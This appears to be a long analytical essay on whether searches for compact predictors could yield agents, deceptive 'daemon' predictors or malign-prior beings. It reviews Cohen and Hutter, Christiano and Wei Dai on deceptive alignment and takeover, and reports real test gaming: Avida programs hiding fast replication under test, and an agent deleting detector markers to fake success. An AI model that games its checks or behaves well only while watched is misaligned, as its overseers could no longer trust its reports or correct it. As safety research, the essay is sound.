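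This is partly a dispute about words, and *Searching for Search* (2022) concedes that researchers don't really know what "search" covers or which algorithms networks learn. But Wentworth's broader definition is the relevant one, because a program that plans efficiently could be an agent even if it never lists many options. Vendrov's argument makes a wasteful search inside a network unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against an efficient planner. It also doesn't apply when the search over programs scores them by full description length and ignores running time, which is where compactness matters most.

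### Whether its goals would reach outside

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists several things that a language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, and an agent that maximises its predictive accuracy over the long run. Only the agent would have a reason to change the world to make it easier to predict.

Langosco pointed out that if a program's goal is to predict the input from a camera as accurately as possible, its best strategy is to take control of the camera and feed it a blank image forever. The obvious solution is to train the predictor on a fixed set of past data and not act on its outputs during training. Manipulating people or hacking the computer would then never improve its score.

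Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing this year. With a forecast of 50%, encoding the outcome takes 1 bit whether or not the bank fails. Now suppose that publishing a forecast of 99% would frighten customers into withdrawing their money, raising the probability of failure to 99%. The average would fall to about 0.08 bits, because publishing the forecast made it accurate. In a file of past records where half the banks failed, the program's forecasts can't change the outcomes, so forecasting 99% takes an average of 3.3 bits per bank.

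A search on a fixed file thus penalises this kind of steering, while a search that selects predictors by how their published forecasts turn out can reward it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) similarly argues that a program can accurately predict the effects of its own outputs without choosing them for those effects, but that selecting versions by their errors after deployment would create pressure to steer the world.

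Langosco still saw a problem even when the data is fixed. A sufficiently general predictor would know that people will act on its outputs after training. It would already be skilled at choosing whatever improves its predictions, and if hacking its hardware became an option, using it would be the natural extension of that skill. Langosco acknowledged that this doesn't necessarily follow and called it only a default assumption.

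One commenter replied that gradient descent would weaken any such tendency early on. A half-trained program would sometimes misjudge its situation and give a worse prediction now in the hope of easier ones later. That would raise its error, and training would adjust the weights responsible. Langosco answered that a program might behave well until it was capable enough to succeed. The commenter pointed out that a program that predicts well in training and then simply crashes would score just as well. Equal scores therefore don't explain why the search would end up with the dangerous program, although they don't rule it out either. (Programs that predict well in order to be selected raise further questions of their own.)

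Program length is another reason to doubt that the best predictor would have goals beyond prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that adding just 10 bits of "agentic instructions" to a theory makes it 1,024 times less likely under a prior that favours short descriptions. Any computation used to plan a takeover would also leave less for prediction.

This reasoning works if the goal is an extra part that the predictor could do without. But an internal optimiser's only goal might be to make accurate predictions, and restricting the methods it may use could take more bits than leaving them open. Langosco makes a similar point in a footnote, saying that "just make good predictions, without doing any weird stuff" is a less simple concept than it seems. To explain why such an optimiser would stay within its own calculation, we need something other than a restriction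 in its goal.

### Cohen and Hutter's reply

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, *AI Magazine*, 2025) offers an explanation based on the information the optimiser has about its own choices. The paper is about imitation learners, which are programs trained to predict what a person would do so that they can act the same way.

Cohen and Hutter's paper begins with a general argument that programs imitating humans are safe. No human has ever taken control of all humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had, so a program that did both would be a very poor imitation of a human. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with the paper's conclusion but objected that people may have lacked the ability, rather than the desire, to take over the world. We have no data on what someone with that much power would do. Another commenter replied that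 most people have little use for extreme wealth and that a good imitator would share this attitude. The first commenter was not convinced and guessed that at least a tenth of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could.

The objection is good, but it affects only this opening argument. That argument wouldn't apply anyway to a search for the best compressor of weather records or computer logs, because there is no human to imitate. Cohen and Hutter's response to what they call the Attention Director Argument is more useful here, since most of it would apply to any predictor.

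They attribute the Attention Director Argument to Yudkowsky's 2008 post. A good predictor has to choose what to think about, and it makes these choices in order to predict accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so the part that makes the choices will notice this and try to take control. Cohen and Hutter first object that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, whereas seizing resources makes most sense for long-term ones. Their main reply then goes as follows:

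1. To choose between computations, the internal optimiser needs a model of what each choice leads to.
2. In a simple model, which they call Model N, a choice affects only the calculation that produces the current prediction.
3. In a more complex one, Model M, a choice also changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, which could affect things around it.
4. Until now, no choice has had a visible effect outside the calculation before the prediction was finished, so both models fit past experience.
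5. An optimiser that prefers simple explanations will therefore use Model N, and will see no point in trying to affect the outside world.

Under Model N, the program can still contain a lot of information about Earth, and it might predict in detail how an engineer would break into a network. But its model of Earth has no connection to its model of what its own choices do.

Cohen and Hutter consider the objection that Model M requires nothing extra, because a program that predicts people has to model Earth anyway, including the computer it runs on. They reply that a description of Earth includes only the choices the optimiser actually makes, while a model for making decisions also has to cover the alternatives. They add that the laws of physics don't specify which events in a model of Earth correspond to the optimiser's choices, so Model M needs additional rules to connect them.

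The reply about alternatives is not very strong. We can use the rules of chess to work out what would follow from a move that nobody made, and a good understanding of computers to work out what would happen if their memory held different values. The program still needs to connect its own choices to particular memory cells in a particular machine, and Cohen and Hutter are right that this takes some bits. But their argument requires Model M to be so much more complex that the optimiser will ignore it.

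We can estimate how complex the connection would have to be to deter a break-in. Suppose the connection takes k bits and the optimiser weights its models as the Solomonoff prior does, so Model M gets a weight of about 2^−k. Suppose also that, if Model M is right, a break-in would save 1 bit on each of the next 10⁹ characters. The expected saving is then 10⁹ × 2^−k bits, which drops below 1 bit when k reaches about 30. If k is 20, the expected saving is about 950 bits, which might well justify an attempt. If k is 50, it is about a millionth of a bit, and almost any other use of the computing time would be better.

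It is hard to tell which side of this line a real program would fall on. Picking out one computer from ten billion takes about 33 bits, and finding the right memory cells takes more. But identifying them could take far fewer bits if the data describe the search and the machine it runs on.

The calculation also shows how much the argument depends on a short-term goal. If the optimiser is concerned only with the next character, the expected saving is about a millionth of a bit even when k is 20. Cohen and Hutter assume such a goal, which seems reasonable for a network that training scores one prediction at a time. The assumption is less certain for a program that the search scores on its total for a long file. Such a program can gain by giving up some accuracy early on, for example to build an index for later use, so the search could favour an optimiser that plans for the whole run.

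The argument depends most, though, on the claim that no choice has had a visible effect outside the calculation. This is plausible for a program that reads a fixed file on an isolated machine, but it fails in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the machine has an internet connection. Once a program has requested a web page and used the contents in a prediction, a model that leaves out the network can't explain the source of that information. The preference for models that fit past experience would then favour one that includes the outside world.

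Cohen and Hutter also consider side channels, which are unintended ways for a calculation to affect its surroundings, such as through a hardware fault. Engineers design computers to avoid these effects in normal use, so the optimiser probably hasn't seen one and would then have no reason to look for one. This is a good argument against a deliberate first attempt to use a side channel, but a program search can also select useful accidents. If a candidate happens to read another program's memory and finds the right answer there, its score will rise, even if no part of it models what happened.

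### A planner inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter trace what they call the Rational Subroutine Argument to a 2023 comment by Yudkowsky. According to the argument, a program that can simulate people working out how to achieve their goals must contain a part that can reason this way. The argument concludes that this part will discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its goals, and will act accordingly.

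Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting people requires only human planning, which is often lazy and far from optimal. Their more basic objection is that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account. The routine will return a list of keystrokes and leave it in memory, and no computers will be made unless something executes them.

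The exception is a routine whose possible actions are writing to the memory cells that hold its output. It would carry out its plan just by finishing. But a predictor uses the routine to work out what some person would do, and writing to those memory cells isn't one of the person's options. I find this more convincing than the reply about attention, because it doesn't depend on how many bits a model takes.

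However, people can easily turn a predictor into an agent. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes doing this by asking the predictor what a capable agent would do next and then taking that action. The resulting agent may perform poorly at first. If it makes a weak move in a chess game, for example, the predictor may treat the move as evidence of a weak player and predict more weak moves. Further training on the model's own outputs reduces this problem, and many developers already use such training to turn language models into assistants. So even if a search selected a predictor with no goals about the outside world, its users could still build an agent from it, for example by using its predictions to operate an email account.

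## Programs that predict well in order to be selected

A compression search can score a program only on data the search already has. A deceptive predictor, which some sources call a "daemon", is a program that predicts this data well in order to be selected and would predict differently once doing so served its goal. It can get the same score as a program that simply predicts.

Suppose the data are 011011011 and the search scores two programs on all nine digits. The steady program predicts that the pattern 011 will repeat forever and gives each predicted digit a probability of 90%. The switching program does the same for nine digits and then predicts the opposite digit each time. Each program encodes the data in about 1.4 bits. Their predictions first differ on the tenth digit, after the search has already chosen a program. The steady program gives 0 a 90% chance there, and the switching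 program gives it 10%.

The search can still favor the steady program because it is shorter. The switching program has to include an instruction to switch and the position of the switch. If this adds 15 bits, the Solomonoff prior gives the steady program about 33,000 times as much weight. But a deceptive predictor doesn't need such an instruction. An agent with a suitable goal could work out that it should predict accurately for now, and notice later when it has more to gain by stopping, just as an accountant who hopes to steal from an employer can keep perfect books for years without having picked a date. Its program still has to contain the agent and the goal, so the search favors it only if including an agent somehow makes the whole program shorter.

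### How simulated beings could steer predictions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that agents of this kind control much of the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument and illustrates how running a program indirectly can make the code shorter. Its example is a hypothetical version of the programming language Python in which programmers have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program of 1,000 letters then takes 10,000. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so programmers could type its four letters ten times each and put the ordinary program in quotation marks, for a total of 1,040 letters. If the new language had safety features that ordinary Python lacked, the shortest programs would bypass them.

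In Christiano's argument, the detour leads through another universe:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive.
2. If such a program runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in its universe and gain control of much of it.
3. The program also needs a rule for producing output, such as reading one particular cell at regular intervals.
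4. The beings discover that their physics is simple and conclude that their universe has some weight in the Solomonoff prior. They work out which cells a short program would probably read.
5. They simulate other universes, look for people who use the prior to make important decisions, and write copies of those people's data into the cells.
6. The program now predicts our data and gains weight. When an important prediction comes up, the beings write whatever symbol suits them.

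For example, if we used the prior to decide which program to write and run next, they might steer us towards one that recreates them in our world. The original program contains no instruction to deceive anyone, so, as Xu points out, the deception doesn't make it longer.

An error lowers the beings' weight, but only if someone later gives the predictor the true symbol. If they give the true symbol a 0.1% chance and an honest program gives it 99%, their weight relative to the honest program falls by a factor of 990, or about 10 bits. A program with a 40-bit lead could therefore make about four such errors before losing its lead. In a daily weather forecast, this would be a minor nuisance, but even one error could do lasting harm if someone relies on it to make an irreversible decision.

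### What the beings save and what they cost

The direct way to model data from a camera is to simulate our universe and then pick out the camera. The laws of physics may have a short description, but specifying one device among everything in the universe takes many more bits. Christiano thought a shorter description of the data could exist.

The beings can save bits by ignoring most of the data they might imitate. Each reference computer gives a different version of the Solomonoff prior. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version that favours the beings. Concentrating on those universes saves 20 to 30 bits, and concentrating on the most important thousandth of decisions saves another 10.

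Xu estimates that the program would need about 4 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for the output rule. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is based on a guess that some arrangement of cells in an 8-by-8 square would eventually lead to intelligent life.

Xu contrasts this with the million bytes or so that it might take to specify our situation, including the decision we are making and our version of the prior. The contrast is misleading because the beings also have to single out our situation from everything else they could imitate. They have an advantage only if they save more bits than they require, and these figures suggest that they don't, since they save at most 40 bits and require at least 80.

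Christiano expects the beings to need far fewer bits. In the comments on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (Cohen, 2021), he argued that the number of bits needed to single out our data depends only on how many predictions the beings want to influence. Suppose the direct model takes 1,000 bits, and the beings divide their efforts equally among 2³⁰⁰ predictions. Singling out ours then takes 300 bits. If describing the beings and their plan takes another 100, their total is 400 bits, well below the direct model's 1,000.

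*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) identifies a flaw in the Solomonoff prior that may make such savings possible. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but the prior gives no preference to programs in which this is true. The beings can use this knowledge to look for people making predictions, while the direct model has to find the camera without it. Wyeth now gives the argument some credence for this reason but still has many reservations.

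### A simpler model without the beings

Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes's worry that a demon might be producing everything he perceived. They reply that another program can make the same savings. The beings choose what to imitate from some distribution over important worlds that they could exploit. A program could sample from that distribution directly, without simulating the beings. If describing the distribution takes 50 bits in our example, this program's total is 350 bits. It has 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the beings' program, and it contains nobody who would insert errors.

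The dispute then comes down to whether it takes fewer bits to describe important predictions directly or to describe a universe whose inhabitants look for them. In the 2021 discussion, Cohen gave rough estimates:

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 bits |
| The output has not yet begun when they do | 18 bits |
| They guess correctly which output they can control | 40 bits, later 25 |
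| They decide to imitate data behind important predictions | 15 bits |
| They decide to insert errors | 5 bits |
| **Total for the beings** | **96 bits, later 81** |
| **Describing important predictions directly** | **30 bits** |

With the later figure, the direct description is 51 bits shorter, which gives it about two quadrillion times the weight. But Cohen's ranges were wide, such as 18 to 100 bits for the direct description and 10 to 50 bits for the emergence of the beings.

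Christiano questioned most of the bit counts assigned to the beings. The last two steps add up to 20 bits, which implies that only one civilisation in a million would try this, and he found that surprisingly low. He also thought that for any rule that finds important predictions, there is a simpler rule that finds something the beings could produce on purpose. For example, a program might read the highest-energy events in a universe, or the most common pattern, and the beings could prepare many such signals at once. Cohen first guessed that a rule for finding the beings' messages and a rule for finding important data would differ by only 8 to 15 bits.

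Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether the beings could control the output. Cohen pointed out that the beings never see it, and that for every program that writes a 1 under some condition, an equally likely one writes a 0. Christiano replied that a wrong guess does little harm. If the beings send light of one colour for 1 and another for 0, and a program reads the colours the other way round, its output won't match our data and that program drops out. The beings only need to guess right in programs that together have more weight than the ones that read our camera. This seems a good answer to the point about ignorance, although the correct guess still takes bits.

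Their motives are harder to settle. Cohen assumed that most beings who tried to influence the output would do so to survive, because they would expect their simulation to end after an error. Christiano replied that nobody runs all these programs. He was imagining a system that reasons about the prior, so the beings exist only as something it thinks about. That removes the threat of being switched off, but also makes it less clear why they would act. Christiano accepted that the whole argument would fail if no beings saw a reason to act in that situation.

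Cohen and Hutter are right that the beings save no bits in locating our data, and their alternative program removes the main reason to expect the beings' program to get more weight. This doesn't prove that it gets less, because nobody has written either program, and an error of 10 bits in estimating the length of either one changes the ratio of their weights about a thousandfold.

### An agent that invents a fast predictor

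In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised a version of this problem that doesn't depend on unlimited computing time. The post describes an AI that answers questions for a person in a sealed room. It plans using the single most probable program that fits its experience, and its prior penalises slow programs.

Simulating quantum physics exactly seems to take exponentially long on an ordinary computer. Wei Dai suggested that the most probable program might therefore be an alien superintelligence that predicts the person using fast approximations it invented, and later uses its position to manipulate them. Cohen answered that a program that simulates aliens, has them choose a fast method and then runs that method must be slower than the method alone. So a penalty on running time should favour the method without the aliens.

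Wei Dai replied that the method might take far more bits to write down than the agent that invents it. He gave the analogy of a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets it to another star is probably a general intelligence with a reason to travel, because a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be much longer.

Suppose the fast method takes 10,000 bits to write down and an agent that can invent it takes 2,000. If each doubling of running time adds a penalty of one bit, as in Levin search, an agent that is 1,000 times slower is penalized about 10 bits more but is 8,000 bits shorter. A much harsher penalty on time could favor the fast method instead.

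Cohen objected that we can speed up the agent only by building more of the method into its program. He argued that this would eventually produce a program containing the whole method plus a plan to misuse it, which is longer than the method alone. The reply was that a small inner loop accounts for most of the running time, so the program needs only that loop built in from the start. Cohen eventually estimated a chance of about one in five that agents of some kind would dominate the original prior, which he considered very high. He later replaced the prior.

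This is the same trade-off as for a module that improves its own methods. Wei Dai also thought that, with a stronger penalty on time, the winner would be an agent written directly into the program, rather than one that evolves in a simulation. However, an agent that invents good methods isn't necessarily deceptive. If its only goal is to predict each symbol accurately, it can start work at once. An agent with some other goal first has to realise that accurate predictions will help it, which requires knowing something about the search.

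### Deceptive alignment in trained networks

The paper by Hubinger and colleagues that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" also describes deceptive alignment, in which a trained network behaves well during training to protect a different goal. As Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for networks that predict people, the network contains an agent with three beliefs:

- It runs on a computer on Earth.
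- Its predictions during training determine how the training changes the network's weights.
- Its predictions after training will affect the world.

The agent predicts accurately so that training doesn't change it, and pursues its own goal later. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this might happen. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and not programs trained to predict.

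Cohen and Hutter first reply that the agent has no reason to form these beliefs because, as in their reply about attention, a model of only the current calculation is enough for its choices. The agent would also have to regard the network that exists after thousands of changes as itself, or at least care what that network does. No fact about physics settles whether the later network is the same agent, and current planning programs work without any view of what they are.

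This reply is strongest for a network that learns only from isolated predictions. A network trained to predict a lot of text about machine learning could learn how training works. It would still need to apply this information to its own choices and have a goal that extends beyond the current prediction. Cohen and Hutter have shown that these are extra requirements, but not that training could never meet them.

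They also reply that the agent couldn't protect itself. The network must contain a part, which they call the subimitator, that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent's only useful job is to approve the subimitator's answer, and they note that "a rock could do that". Training should therefore replace the agent with a fixed "yes", or reuse its weights for something that improves the predictions, such as spotting exceptions. The agent can't prevent this by choosing its outputs carefully, because it can only approve the answer or spoil it, while each training step may change millions of weights.

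Cohen and Hutter expect much the same result even if the agent and the subimitator share weights. They compare this case to a network that names the subject of a picture or the artist of a recording. If its training continues with pictures only, it will gradually lose its ability to recognise artists. They concede that the argument isn't conclusive and depends partly on the network's design.

Gradual replacement of this kind requires gradient descent. A search that scores finished programs doesn't gradually remove unused parts, but its length penalty favors programs without them. If a program contains a complete predictor and a million-bit agent that only approves its answers, removing the agent makes the program a million bits shorter. Neither process would remove Wei Dai's agent so easily, because that agent invents the methods that make the predictions accurate. The argument against deceptive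 predictors is therefore much stronger when the agent only supervises a predictor than when it does some of the predicting.

### What carries over to a search over efficient programs

The simulated universes require practically unlimited computation. With a total budget of 10³⁰ steps, Levin search never reaches Xu's 128-bit program. An 80-bit program, at the low end of Xu's range, would get about 800,000 steps, enough to update an 8-by-8 square of cells about 13,000 times. Life on Earth took billions of years to evolve beings capable of studying physics. Guided searches can find longer programs, but they still have to run those programs on real hardware. Xu accepts that the argument may not matter in practice, because the Solomonoff prior is so hard to compute.

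The beings would need a great deal of computation even after they had evolved. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) describes a program containing a universe whose inhabitants simulate a second universe, where somebody runs a procedure that tries out many programs. The plan works only if the beings can understand that procedure well enough to control it, using much less computing power than the procedure takes to run. A commenter replied that such savings are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. That is true, but it doesn't show that a large enough shortcut exists here.

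A reviewer of Xu's post argued that the danger can arise even if the predictor simulates no one. A sufficiently intelligent predictor could reason about which beings would be likely to simulate it, conclude that its data come from them, and expect the data to change in whatever way they would want. The reviewer said this requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning ability. The reviewer also warned against relying on predictors to lack that ability, since more capable systems might acquire it.

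This version avoids the enormous running time but requires difficult reasoning from the predictor. The predictor would have to estimate what civilisations in other universes want, with no way to check the answer, and do so precisely enough to change a prediction. A search on a fixed file would not select for this reasoning unless it improved predictions of the file.

The compact agent in Wei Dai's argument is a more plausible result of an efficient search. It would have to be shorter than the methods it invents, be fast enough to invent them during scoring, and have a goal that extends beyond the scored data. It would also have to know that a search was scoring it. It could learn almost nothing about that from a file of weather records, but a large file of internet text might well describe the kind of search that was running it.

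## What real searches for programs and predictors have produced

Nobody has run a search over all programs, but people have run smaller searches for more than thirty years, and some of these produced abilities nobody asked for.

### Programs that copy themselves

Around 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and released it into the memory of a simulated computer called Tierra. The copies competed for memory and processor time, and random changes made some differ from their parents. They evolved behaviours Ray hadn't planned, including the parasitism and symbiosis that *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes. One early parasite had only 45 instructions. It had lost its own copying code but could still copy itself by running a neighbour's, because Tierra let every program read and run the others' code.

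Ray wrote the first replicator by hand, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started from random bytes. Its "soup" held 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a language with ten instructions for moving around, changing a byte, copying a byte and looping. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program for up to 8,192 steps and split it in two again, without scoring any program. A program could overwrite its own code and its partner's, so the halves often came out changed.

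In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected this with a file compressor, because a soup full of copies compresses far better than one full of random bytes. When they stopped the runs after 128 rounds, only 3 in 1,000 had a takeover. Turning off random mutation also made little difference. They concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

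A follow-up by some of the same researchers weakens that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested each program for the ability to copy itself, without waiting for a takeover. On average, the soup went through 5 million programs before the first replicator appeared. Generating each program independently from 64 random bytes took 29 million programs, but choosing the bytes so that about half were instructions took only 450,000. Also making it easier to line up a copy with the original reduced this to 94,000. The replicators needed interaction to spread, but interaction was a fairly poor way to find them.

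One success in 29 million attempts is equivalent to guessing about 25 bits correctly. Each program has 512 bits, but most of them can take any value without stopping the copying. With the best distribution, the number of bits to guess falls to about 17. Both figures are far below the 100 bits or so that a blind search could manage on a real computer.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and sometimes jumps. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language, and no replicators appeared in billions of executions. Even if half of the 200 bits in the 25-byte replicator could vary freely, a blind search would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to find it. Whether a search finds replicators by accident therefore depends a great deal on the language.

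These replicators are neither agents nor self-improving programs. Each runs the same copying loop whatever is next to it, without comparing actions or predicting their results. Mutation and competition may make later generations copy more reliably, but no program improves its own copying method. Copying spreads here because the programs share memory and can overwrite each other. A compression search that gives each candidate its own memory wouldn't favor copying, since a second copy of a program doesn't improve the first one's predictions.

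### High scores that nobody wanted

Most searches do have a score, and candidates often raise it in ways the programmer didn't intend. Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that moved fast, but his search produced tall, stiff ones that picked up speed easily by falling over. In a project on automatic bug-fixing, a test checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. The search made the program return an empty list, which passed because nothing in it was out of order. Another test compared the output with a file of correct answers, and a candidate got a perfect score after deleting the file.

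A lossless compressor can't get a good score by returning nothing, because the decoder has to restore every byte. It could still get a good score without compressing the file if the decoder had access to the original or if the candidate could change the recorded size. The score is sound only if the people running the search have prevented both.

One account in the collection bears directly on deceptive predictors. Charles Ofria worked with Avida, a system like Tierra, in which programs earn extra processor time by doing small calculations. He wanted to stop mutations from speeding up replication, so he had the system test every mutant in isolation and remove those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Replication rates levelled off but then began to rise again, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they detected the inputs used in the test.

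Ofria then used the same kind of inputs in the test as in the main environment. Programs then appeared that randomly either did or skipped the calculations that sped up their copying. A mutant that did them half the time had about an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by monitoring replication rates in the main environment.

These programs behaved differently under test because of a simple condition on their input, without having a plan or understanding what a test was, so such behaviour isn't proof of an agent. The condition evolved because the programs went on competing after the test, and those that passed it and then copied themselves quickly left more descendants. A single compression search on a fixed file has no competition after the test, but a developer who repeatedly selects predictors, uses them and builds the next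 search on the most successful ones would create something closer to Ofria's situation.

### Searches in which a language model writes the candidates

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, replaces random mutation with a language model. It keeps a population of programs, uses the company's Gemini models to modify the better ones, and tests every result automatically. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, cutting total training time by about 1%.

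AlphaEvolve's search improved the training of the Gemini models that it relied on. But people chose which calculation to improve, wrote the test and put the result to use. AlphaEvolve had no goal of its own to improve Gemini or matrix calculations.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) aims at self-improvement openly. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version tests its changes instead. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The search then repeats four steps:

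1. Pick an agent from an archive, with a preference for those that score well and have few descendants.
2. Have it examine its own failures and edit its own code.
3. Test the new version on programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive if it still works.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software bugs, up from 20% at the start. On a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share it solved rose from 14% to 31%. The edits included better tools for viewing and changing files and a routine that generates several solutions and compares them. The language model never changed. In a version of the experiment where the original agent made all the edits, the scores rose less, which suggests the later agents had become better at making improvements.

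This is real self-improvement by the definition used here, but the researchers asked for it. They wrote the loop, told each agent to improve itself and chose a score that rewards programming skill, which an agent needs to edit itself. The experiment is better evidence about the path to self-improvement, because the language model's edits worked often enough for the score to rise step by step. A search for good compressors of weather records, even with the same generator, would have neither the instruction to self-improve nor a score that rewards programming skill.

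The researchers also tried to use the system to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had run tests. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector looked for, much as the bug-fixing candidate had deleted the answers.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried language models on a task closer to the search for predictors, taken from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps, at a cost of very roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation in the measurements.

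When a search runs many candidates and keeps the best score, the winner may owe its score to random variation. The real gains were also small partly because people had already optimised the code so much. METR (2026) points out that easier benchmarks have the opposite problem, since agents might solve textbook problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use. Stronger models have come out since the test.

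### Language-model pretraining and the Hutter Prize

The largest search for predictors so far is pretraining, the stage in which a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in November 2026, describes modern AI development as mostly training a compressor and then drawing out its abilities.

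*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can work as a compressor. The team connected DeepMind's Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion weights, to an arithmetic coder. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to about 8.3% of its original size. Although Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, it also compressed patches of photographs to 43.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, and recordings of speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, even though those formats are specialised for images and audio. Chinchilla could find patterns in such data because it adapts to what it has just read.

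The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter has offered for about twenty years to encourage work on AI through compression, uses the same gigabyte. The total to beat is 110,793,128 bytes, or about 11.1% of the original, and each further 1% reduction earns €5,000. Bell shows in *The Hutter Prize* that gzip gets the file down to about 322 million bytes. Chinchilla's 8.3% would win easily if the rules didn't count the size of the decompressor. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the file.

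The prize thus scores entries by strict description length, and its winners have been small, carefully tuned programs. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that they have had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, because counting the weights against a single gigabyte excludes the kind of network that has driven progress. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text would need to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size.

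With enough text, a large network can still give a smaller total size, even counting its weights. On the Wikipedia file, Chinchilla's compressed output, excluding its weights, is smaller than the prize record by about 2.8% of the original file size. If both kept up those rates, the saving would equal the size of Chinchilla's weights after about 5 terabytes of similar text, and developers now train on tens of terabytes.

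Fabrice Bellard's compressor nncp avoids storing its network's weights. It starts with an untrained network and trains it on the text it has already encoded. The decoder repeats the same training on the text it has already restored, so its weights always match the encoder's. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* notes that a version with 56 million weights beat cmix, a leading conventional compressor, on the prize's file using a single graphics processor. The prize allows roughly one ordinary processor core and less than 10 gigabytes of memory. A short program can therefore produce a large trained network, although nncp never changes its method of learning.

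### What better compression has brought

OpenAI measures its base models, which have only been pretrained, by their log-perplexity on part of its own source code that they have not trained on. Log-perplexity is the average compressed length per token, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of written reasoning. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, though it compressed the source code to a length only 23% shorter than GPT-3.5 did.

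Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. This supports one part of Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, that a search only for better prediction can find a program with powerful abilities nobody specified, including skill at cybersecurity. It also means that people get little warning from the score before a new ability appears.

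The search has been speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports two concerns about the comparison between old and new models: the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. If a newer model splits the same code into more tokens, each token will be easier to predict even if the code as a whole is not. But that change came with GPT-4o, long before progress sped up in 2026, so it can't explain the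 acceleration.

OpenAI attributes most of the search's acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation. It also says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Some self-improvement is therefore taking place, but it depends on a company to ask the models for ideas, test those ideas and pay for the next training run.

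### How a predictor becomes an agent

A base model only returns probabilities for the next token, and during pretraining nothing executes the text it predicts. If the training data contain a command that deletes a disk, the model learns to assign that command a high probability in contexts where it is likely to appear, without running it.

Developers turn a pretrained model into an agent by adding software and further training. The software repeatedly picks a token using the model's probabilities and appends it to the text. When the text contains a command, the software runs it and appends the output, so the model's next prediction can take the result into account. Much of the further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks and the training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Unlike pretraining, which rewards a model for matching a fixed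 text, reinforcement learning rewards it for the effects of its outputs.

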